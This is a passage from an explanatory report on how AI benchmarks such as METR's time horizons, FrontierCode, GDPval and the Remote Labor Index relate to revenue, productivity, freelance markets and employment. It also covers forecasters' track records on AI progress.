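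From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon, or the length of task that models complete half the time, doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), models should complete a task 80% of the time about two doublings, or 14 months, after they complete it half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the earlier set.

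So far, horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend predicted. At one doubling every 207 days, a model released a year after o3 would have had a horizon of about six hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

### Criticisms and the end of the curve

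METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. But scores on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates, which gives some support for extrapolating the trend.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on whose working times set the human baseline. When METR compared people fixing problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the code well.

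The longest tasks now matter most, but their human completion times are the least certain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that the interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake had cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

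By then the task set was close to saturation, as METR (2026) had acknowledged in its February progress report. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, METR had added no new measurements by early October, so the best-known curve of AI progress had gone at least five months without an update while the models kept improving.

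Epoch AI and METR have since built MirrorCode, a test with longer tasks in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The researchers guessed that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. No model completed any of the largest programs. MirrorCode is also far tidier than an ordinary software job, because a model that has to match an existing program exactly can keep checking its own work.

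### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers may reject code that passes every test because it duplicates existing functions, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to change later. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to check for such problems. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed the faults that would make them reject a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets, such as readability.

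One task requires a program to print all its warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The user would see the correct text, but if someone later redirected warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the change.

On the 50 hardest tasks in the June 2026 version, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on more projects and requires larger changes. Its instructions also specify less. For example, a report may mention only one of two places where a bug occurs, and a good solution fixes both.

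| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are average scores, in which a rejected solution scores zero and an accepted one may score less than 100%. The acceptance rate must therefore be at least as high as the score, so maintainers would accept at least about half of Fable's solutions.

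FrontierCode has no human baseline either, and maintainers reject many changes proposed by people. Cognition also benefits if buyers believe that coding is far from solved, though its own model did poorly on the new version. Still, FrontierCode is probably a better guide than SWE-bench to the value of AI's code, because firms have to maintain code after it passes the tests.

### Revenue and use

Customers were paying for AI coding tools before SWE-bench existed. In June 2022 GitHub put Copilot on general sale, a tool that mostly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. By July 2024 Microsoft said Copilot was a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018.

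Revenue grew much faster once models could handle whole tasks. The code editor Cursor reached annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) of $100 million in January 2025 and $1 billion that November. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, for general use in May 2025 and reported annualized revenue of $1 billion by November and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. The two products' figures should not be added together, because Cursor pays Anthropic and other companies for the models it uses.

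AI tools have also spread widely among programmers. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of programmers who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 70% in 2023 to 84% in 2025. By early 2026, Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, according to METR (2026).

AI companies are among the heaviest users of AI coding tools. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. At Anthropic, the amount of code each contributor merged per day was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, thinks AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the figure was 2.5 (Kwa 2026).

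Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa estimates the gain in a researcher's output with a standard economic model:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Here $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is now the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. AI tends to use more lines for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from METR's earlier data, code truly increases by a factor of about 4.4 and output by about 2.1. Some of the code may be barely useful, such as code for a chart nobody would have bothered to make by hand.

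Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that its overall AI progress had sped up by well under a factor of two. The two estimates are compatible because overall progress also depends on computing power.

Epoch AI found similar signs at OpenAI. In the public code of OpenAI's agent Codex, a small but growing share of contributors' working days produced changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These times were estimated by AI models, which makes them weaker evidence than measured times.

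### METR's trials with experienced developers

In the best-known experiment on productivity, AI slowed programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

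Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified months earlier, so a model could solve about half of a realistic benchmark and still fail to help experts. The setting was unfavorable to AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers also suggests this, since people who know their code well have less to gain from an assistant that doesn't know it.

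METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

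Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had made refusing easier by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Some developers also ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

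METR is redesigning the experiment. The options include shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks that the developers do not choose, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop developers from holding back tasks but make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI. The failure of the second trial is good evidence of adoption, though the first trial showed that programmers can like a tool that slows them down.

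### Young programmers' jobs

The most discussed evidence on employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, which uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company. By July 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while the number of older developers had held steady or grown.

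Across all occupations, the researchers compared young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI with young workers in less exposed jobs at the same firms. Employment in the exposed group fell by 13% relative to the other group. A revised version of the paper that November put the figure at 16%. The relative decline is larger than the actual percentage fall in exposed jobs when employment in the other jobs grows. For example, if employment falls by 6% in exposed jobs and rises by 8% in the others, the relative decline is 13%, because 0.94 divided by 1.08 is 0.87.

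Programming had other troubles at the same time. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, which made investors less willing to fund software that would earn money only years later. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Meta roughly doubled its staff between 2019 and 2022, then announced 11,000 layoffs three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. From 2022 until the law changed in 2025, US tax rules also made firms spread the deduction for software development over several years.

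Comparing workers within the same firm partly solves this problem. If high interest rates make a company cut all its junior staff equally, the comparison shows no effect. But if a company cuts junior programmers because it hired too many of them, it would still look as if AI had replaced them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes over-hiring a less convincing explanation for exposed jobs in general but doesn't show what happened to programmers at technology firms.

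The timing is the strongest reason to doubt that coding agents caused the early decline. Young developers' employment peaked in late 2022, and a year later the best model still solved only 2% of SWE-bench. Even without capable agents, chatbots that answered simple programming questions might have reduced the need for beginners before then, and firms might have stopped hiring because they expected better tools. Agents that can do much of a junior programmer's job arrived in 2025, when the first version of the payroll study was ending.

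When code gets cheaper, employers may also order more of it, as hospitals did with scans. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young programmers somewhat, but payroll data do not yet show how much of the decline it caused.

### The lead time

| Signal | Outcome | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First SWE-bench result, 2% (October 2023) | Cursor and Claude Code each reach $1 billion in annualized revenue (November 2025) | About 2 years |
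| 49% on SWE-bench Verified (October 2024) | The same | About 1 year |
| 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified (November 2025) | The same | None |
| First SWE-bench result (October 2023) | Copilot on sale (June 2022) | None: sales came first |
| First SWE-bench result (October 2023) | Fall in young developers' employment (from late 2022) | None: the fall came first |

Benchmark scores gave investors about a year of useful warning. In October 2023 they had only one very low score, which was not enough to show a trend. By October 2024 scores had clearly improved, and the largest revenue gains were still to come. When scores neared saturation in November 2025, both products were already selling at a rate of $1 billion a year.

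It is too early to calculate the lead time between benchmark gains and changes in employment. If agents reduce junior hiring, the decline should deepen from 2025 onward and be larger at firms that use agents heavily than at similar firms that do not. Translators' employment fell five years after Google switched to neural translation, so a lag of one to three years after the 2024 benchmark gains would be consistent with that precedent only if software firms adjust faster.

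Talent flows add little evidence about coding because Akcigit and colleagues did not separately count researchers who worked on it. If the signal is researchers' faster move to large companies after 2017, it came about five years before Copilot went on sale, but it would have pointed equally well to almost any other use of language models.

### Why coding may be exceptional

A computer can check much of a programmer's work in seconds, so an agent can run the tests, read the error and try again as it works. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, told Epoch AI that on a precisely specified task, an AI can check how much it has left to do and so can keep going for a very long time. An agent gets no such immediate feedback on a lawyer's brief or a nurse's decision.

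Developers can also use automatic checks to train models, by rewarding each fix that passes. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training tasks from other projects alongside SWE-bench. AI companies have another reason to focus on coding, because better coding models speed up their own research. Scores may therefore rise faster in programming than in fields where good training tasks are scarce and AI companies have less to gain.

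Programmers can also adopt AI tools more easily than most workers. They already work on computers, can install a new tool in minutes and don't need a regulator's permission to use it. If the AI makes a mistake, they can usually undo the change before it harms anyone.

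## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two tests of paid work

In the fall of 2025, researchers published two benchmarks that cover many kinds of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval tests whether professionals prefer an AI's work to a person's. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether a client would accept an AI's work on a real freelance project. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, matched professionals on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects.

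### The comparison with professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they took the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human and AI versions without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Some graders may have guessed anyway, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its output.

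Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about two months after the GDPval paper appeared, then reached human parity, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Defining parity as a score of 50% is slightly generous because ties count in the AI's favor. A model that won 40% of comparisons, tied 10% and lost 50% would reach parity even though graders preferred the professional's work more often.

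### Projects that freelancers had finished

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected most of their projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They kept 240, including architectural drawings, animated videos, sound effects and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

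Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if most of them think it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus was mostly completing the cheaper ones. Among the failed attempts, one agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and in some architectural projects the house changed from one view to the next.

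| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which puts the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3%.

Part of the rise came from giving the models more resources and feedback. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A separate AI critic also reviewed each project and asked for changes. But Opus 4.8 had a similar setup with a smaller budget and scored 8.3%, about half Fable 5's score, so better models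 probably account for much of the increase.

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's claim that the RLI score doubles every three months. That matches the record so far, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in about a year. The doubling can't continue for long, because two more would take the score past 100%. The score also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work, because the RLI leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take months to judge.

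### Why GPT-5.2 did so well on one and so badly on the other

The RLI's projects take people an average of 29 hours, compared with about 7 hours for GDPval's tasks. But length is probably not the main reason for the difference in results, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on RLI projects that had taken people longer. The Center therefore does not use METR's time horizon to summarize the RLI results.

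Stricter grading is not an obvious explanation either. AI work that is acceptable but slightly weaker than the professional's loses the comparison on GDPval, but it can pass on the RLI if it satisfies the brief equally well and its quality is not significantly lower.

The type of work seems to matter most. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas many RLI projects require 3D models, technical drawings, video or audio. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the RLI failures to agents that could not check and correct their work. An agent can reread a report it has written, but to check a 3D model of a house it has to open the right program and look at the house from several sides. Patwardhan and colleagues found that checking helps on GDPval too. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when they improved its instructions, including by telling it to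 convert its files to images and inspect them.

The two results for GPT-5.2 are therefore compatible. A forecaster would have overestimated AI's ability to do design work by looking only at GDPval, and underestimated its ability to write reports by looking only at the RLI.

### Ho's case against GDPval

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, argued in February 2026 that GDPval had fallen short as a leading indicator. AI had matched professionals on it, yet the economic effects were still muted. Ho blamed the way researchers build benchmarks. They want tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose clean, closed tasks, which leave out much of the mess of real work.

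The lack of economic effects was weak evidence at that point, because GPT-5.2 was less than two months old. The number of US translators began to fall about three years after Microsoft announced human parity in translation.

Ho's point about clean tasks is much stronger, and Patwardhan and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, cutting details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, using private personal data or running a company's own software.

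Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, call this missing element organizational difficulty. In their example, a human resources employee has to determine the official start dates of a group of workers after a merger. The calculation is trivial once the employee knows the rules, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential.

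Benchmarks typically put all the relevant information in the request. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 23% were described as including even one of six organizational conditions, such as scattered information or the need for someone's approval. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the benchmarks. Two of the four researchers also work at Mercor, which makes benchmarks of professional work and may gain from demand for new ones.

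### Three tasks from Ho's own job

Ho proposed that people test AI on their own work and began with three of his tasks. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted a result as a success only if he would use it.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date by which Ho gives even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for a complex economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
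| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the article and revised it twice in response to about 40 comments from Ho. The publishing task takes Ho about two hours, most of it tedious copying and formatting. He expects AI to manage this task sooner than the article, although he finds both easier than building the website.

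The forecasts for 2026 do not come due until December 31, and they will say little about Ho's judgment even then. If the three outcomes are independent, he should expect all three tasks to remain unsolved with probability

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 77\%$$

so three failures would be unsurprising. A success would be more informative.

Ho assumed METR's time horizon would double about twice a year, from around 6 hours in February to about a day by December. At that pace it would have been under 8 hours in April, but METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced that month. Even the low end of METR's range, 8.5 hours, is above Ho's path. He used this trend to judge the website task, so his 10% estimate for it may have been too low.

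The publishing task depends on using a computer through its screen. For this kind of work, Ho cites time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures. Anthropic now reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark of computer use. That is encouraging, but Ho argues that success on benchmarks may not carry over to tasks like his.

Ho does not expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three tasks. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, its staff could spend more time asking good follow-up questions during recording. A forecast that treats a job as a fixed list of tasks will therefore tend to predict automation too early.

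His method has obvious weaknesses. He chose the tasks and judged the results himself, he knew an AI had produced them, and three tasks cannot represent even one job. The test would be much more informative if many people in different occupations wrote down such tasks and forecasts and repeated it every few months.

### Cheap proxies and harder tests

In 2025 Ho and his Epoch AI colleague Jean-Stanislas Denain suggested that the gap between benchmarks and work arose because researchers had underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016, hardly anyone working on language models thought of using them for paid work, so simple, cheap tests were enough to compare them until the models became too capable for those tests.

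If that is right, researchers should have built more realistic benchmarks once AI became more capable, and they have. Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. The RLI uses work that professionals had already sold, and Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether the people who run a software project would accept the AI's changes. Epoch AI points to the Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, as an even more realistic test.

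Organizational difficulty is becoming more common in benchmarks too. In Barres and colleagues' sample, only 1 of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 was described as including any, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Some of that increase comes from changes in which benchmarks the public indexes track.

The RLI is a good reply to the claim that benchmarks are bound to miss real work, because it is evidence that a more realistic test can still show rapid progress. But realism makes a benchmark slower and more expensive to run, and it can make results harder to compare. If a model runs a café, for example, the café may lose money because its neighborhood is quiet, and researchers cannot rerun the same month with a different model.

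### A job with ten linked tasks

A high score on single tasks can be compatible with a low success rate on whole jobs. Suppose a job consists of ten linked tasks, and one mistake in any of them spoils the result. If an AI does each task correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the whole job right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

Now suppose someone checks each task before the next one starts, and finds and repairs a share $c$ of the mistakes. The chance becomes

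$$P = \left(1 - 0.1(1-c)\right)^{10}$$

| Share of mistakes found and repaired | Each task correct | Whole job correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 95% | 60% |
| Four in five | 98% | 82% |
| 19 in 20 | 99.5% | 95% |

Finding four in five mistakes raises the success rate for each task by only 8 percentage points, but it more than doubles the success rate for the whole job.

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. If the success rate on each task rose from 69% to 91.5%, the rate for the whole job would rise from about 2.4% to 41%, almost exactly the rise on the RLI. This is only an illustration, because if RLI projects were chains of independent tasks, the longer ones should be harder, and they are not. Mistakes probably cluster, since a model that cannot use a drawing program will fail at every step that needs it. Clustering makes success on the whole job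 more likely than this calculation suggests.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much. In their data a professional needs 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, so it works 90 times as fast as the professional. Suppose the professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

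$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the review time, $H$ is the time to do the task by hand and $w$ is the model's win rate. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, which gives $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404$, or about 360 minutes. That is 11% less than the 404 minutes a professional takes by hand.

At a win rate of 50%, the professional would save about 22% of their time. Even if the AI's work were always good enough, reviewing it would take 109 minutes, so the professional could work at most about 3.6 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the procedure took longer than working without AI.

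This helps explain why human parity on GDPval need not have a large economic effect right away. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the professional starts again whenever the AI's version loses. When other professionals rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. The estimate also leaves out the time that supervisors spend checking human work. On the other hand, the professionals rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the estimate does not include the cost of such mistakes.

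Checking could become much cheaper if AI could do it too. The critic used in the July RLI tests improved results, but an AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace its human evaluators worked badly. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%, so people rejected at least 65% of the work that the judge approved. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which a reviewer could notice only by opening the 3D file.

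### From better models to more productive people

People who check an AI's work do not always improve it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* describes an experiment that Ali Merali ran after the translation experiment, similar in design, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. He again assigned the models at random, and experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7.

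On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5, while the best models working alone scored above 6. People who used a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the best models' work worse, even though Merali paid a bonus for grades of 5 or higher. A company could therefore buy a much better model and see no improvement in its reports unless its staff changed how they used it.

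Each year of AI model progress cut the time for analytical tasks by 10.7%. For tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the cut was 4.8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But Merali's participants had ordinary chatbots that could not operate the other software themselves, so this result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

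Merali extrapolates from these results to a 20% gain in US productivity over ten years. This projection is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because it assumes that model progress will keep cutting task times by 8% a year and that tasks of about 26 minutes in three occupations represent a fifth of the work in the economy.

Wan and colleagues used language models to write realistic requests for all 1,016 occupations in the US government's classification, far more than GDPval covers, at about one five-hundredth of the cost. Models' scores on these requests predicted their GDPval performance in each occupation better than general benchmarks did. The result is useful if GDPval is a good guide to economic value, but the study doesn't link scores to sales or wages.

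Their simulation of chatbot use also suggests that in 47% of occupations, current models could save workers substantial time on at least half of their tasks, though they note that this doesn't guarantee higher productivity or job losses.

### The falling price of a score

A model can match people on a benchmark and still cost too much to use, so the price of a given score matters as well. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast this price falls. They collected prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and fitted the equation

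$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

Here $s$ is the share of questions a model gets right, and $t$ is time. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how the price changes when the score stays the same. The data include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3, and cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest. The evidence is good for science and mathematics tests but poor for coding, because Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, too few to show that the price fell at all.

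If the same trend applied to freelance projects, Fable 5's July 2026 budget of $150 would shrink to between $15 and $30 by July 2027, compared with the $200 that a professional charged for the median project. A high score could then lead to an economic effect a year or two later simply because the AI had become cheaper. But customers often want the newest model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. Human checking would not get cheaper at this rate either.

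### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. This works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in unrelated subjects. Its main use is to show whether AI progress is speeding up, which a single benchmark does poorly because it eventually saturates.

Nobody is sure why the scores move together. AI companies may train for each subject separately and make sure that every release improves on all of them. There may also be a general ability behind the scores, somewhat like general intelligence in people. The explanation matters for forecasts because improvement in a general ability would probably carry over to work that no benchmark covers, while improvement from separate training might not.

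No one has yet shown how much revenue a point on the index corresponds to, though Epoch AI mentioned this in August 2026 as something one might hope for. One could test for a link by checking whether a company's sales grow faster after its models pull ahead of its competitors' on the index, after accounting for price and marketing. Showing only that the index and AI companies' revenue have both risen would not be enough, because the same is true of almost any two growing quantities.

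### The market for freelance work

Any economic effect should be clearest in the freelance market that supplied most of the RLI's projects. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports that, according to Upwork's chief executive, AI has reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median RLI project. On Fiverr, a rival platform, active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September 2026, while annual spending per buyer rose by 12.9%, which implies that total spending fell by about 18%.

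AI may not have caused all of that fall. There is no comparison with similar markets that AI could not affect, so other causes can't be ruled out. Some clients are also buying more. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets for AI-related projects, though both companies benefit from that message.

The RLI also could not have predicted the decline, because demand for freelance writing fell by about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, more than two years before the RLI existed. Clients could use a chatbot for a short article long before any AI could complete a whole design project. As with translation, an investor who waited for high scores on complete projects would have missed the first effects.

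The RLI may still predict what happens to larger and more complex projects. If it does, freelance work should shrink over the next few years in the categories where AI's scores have risen most, compared with those where AI still fails.

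## How forecasts of benchmarks, AI revenue and growth turned out

In recent years forecasters have predicted the next year's benchmark scores fairly well but have badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Most of their forecasts about growth and employment are for 2030 or later. Because they published numbers and dates in advance, their forecasts are easier to judge than Khosla's recollection of what he expected in 2017.

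### Counting years and researchers

One forecast uses the number of researchers and ignores benchmarks altogether. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats each year since 1956, when AI research began, as a trial that could have produced AGI but failed. If $f$ is the chance of success on the first trial, then after $n$ failed trials the chance of success on the next is

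$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

Davidson's central value for $f$ is 1/300. There had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the chance for the following year was 1/364, or about 0.27%. It falls slightly with each further failure, and the chance of AGI within the 16 years to the end of 2036 is

$$1 - \frac{363}{364} \times \frac{364}{365} \times \dots \times \frac{378}{379} = 1 - \frac{363}{379} \approx 4.2\%$$

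The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 depends heavily on $f$. A traditional choice of 1/2, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, gives 20%, but it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson instead looked at how often ambitious research programs succeed and how often new technologies transform work. He calls these arguments weak and accepts any value of $f$ from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a chance between 1.5% and 8.9%.

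Counting researchers' effort instead of years roughly doubles the central estimate. In this version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the work people have ever done on AI. Davidson assumes that this total grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% in a typical research field. A year of AI research therefore contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a typical field's year. Measured in typical years, the 64 years of failure become about 159 and the 16 years ahead become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

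$$\frac{40}{300 + 159 + 40 - 1} \approx 8\%$$

This is close to a formal version of the talent signal, which turns out to be fairly weak. The chance would be 3.2% if research effort grew by 3% a year, and 11% if it grew by 21%. Davidson's sources gave growth rates across that whole range, and most of the rates were based on counts of papers or conference attendance because nobody had a good count of researchers.

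The model forecasts AGI, not revenue, employment or growth, and it does not take into account what AI can already do. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version will give a 10/379 (2.6%) chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036, regardless of what AI has learned to do since 2021. Davidson intended his figures as a starting point for people to adjust using such evidence.

### Benchmark forecasts

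In 2022, even very good forecasters underestimated AI. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

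| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

However, the forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to be $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports Khosla's preference for trend curves over expert opinion, although many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

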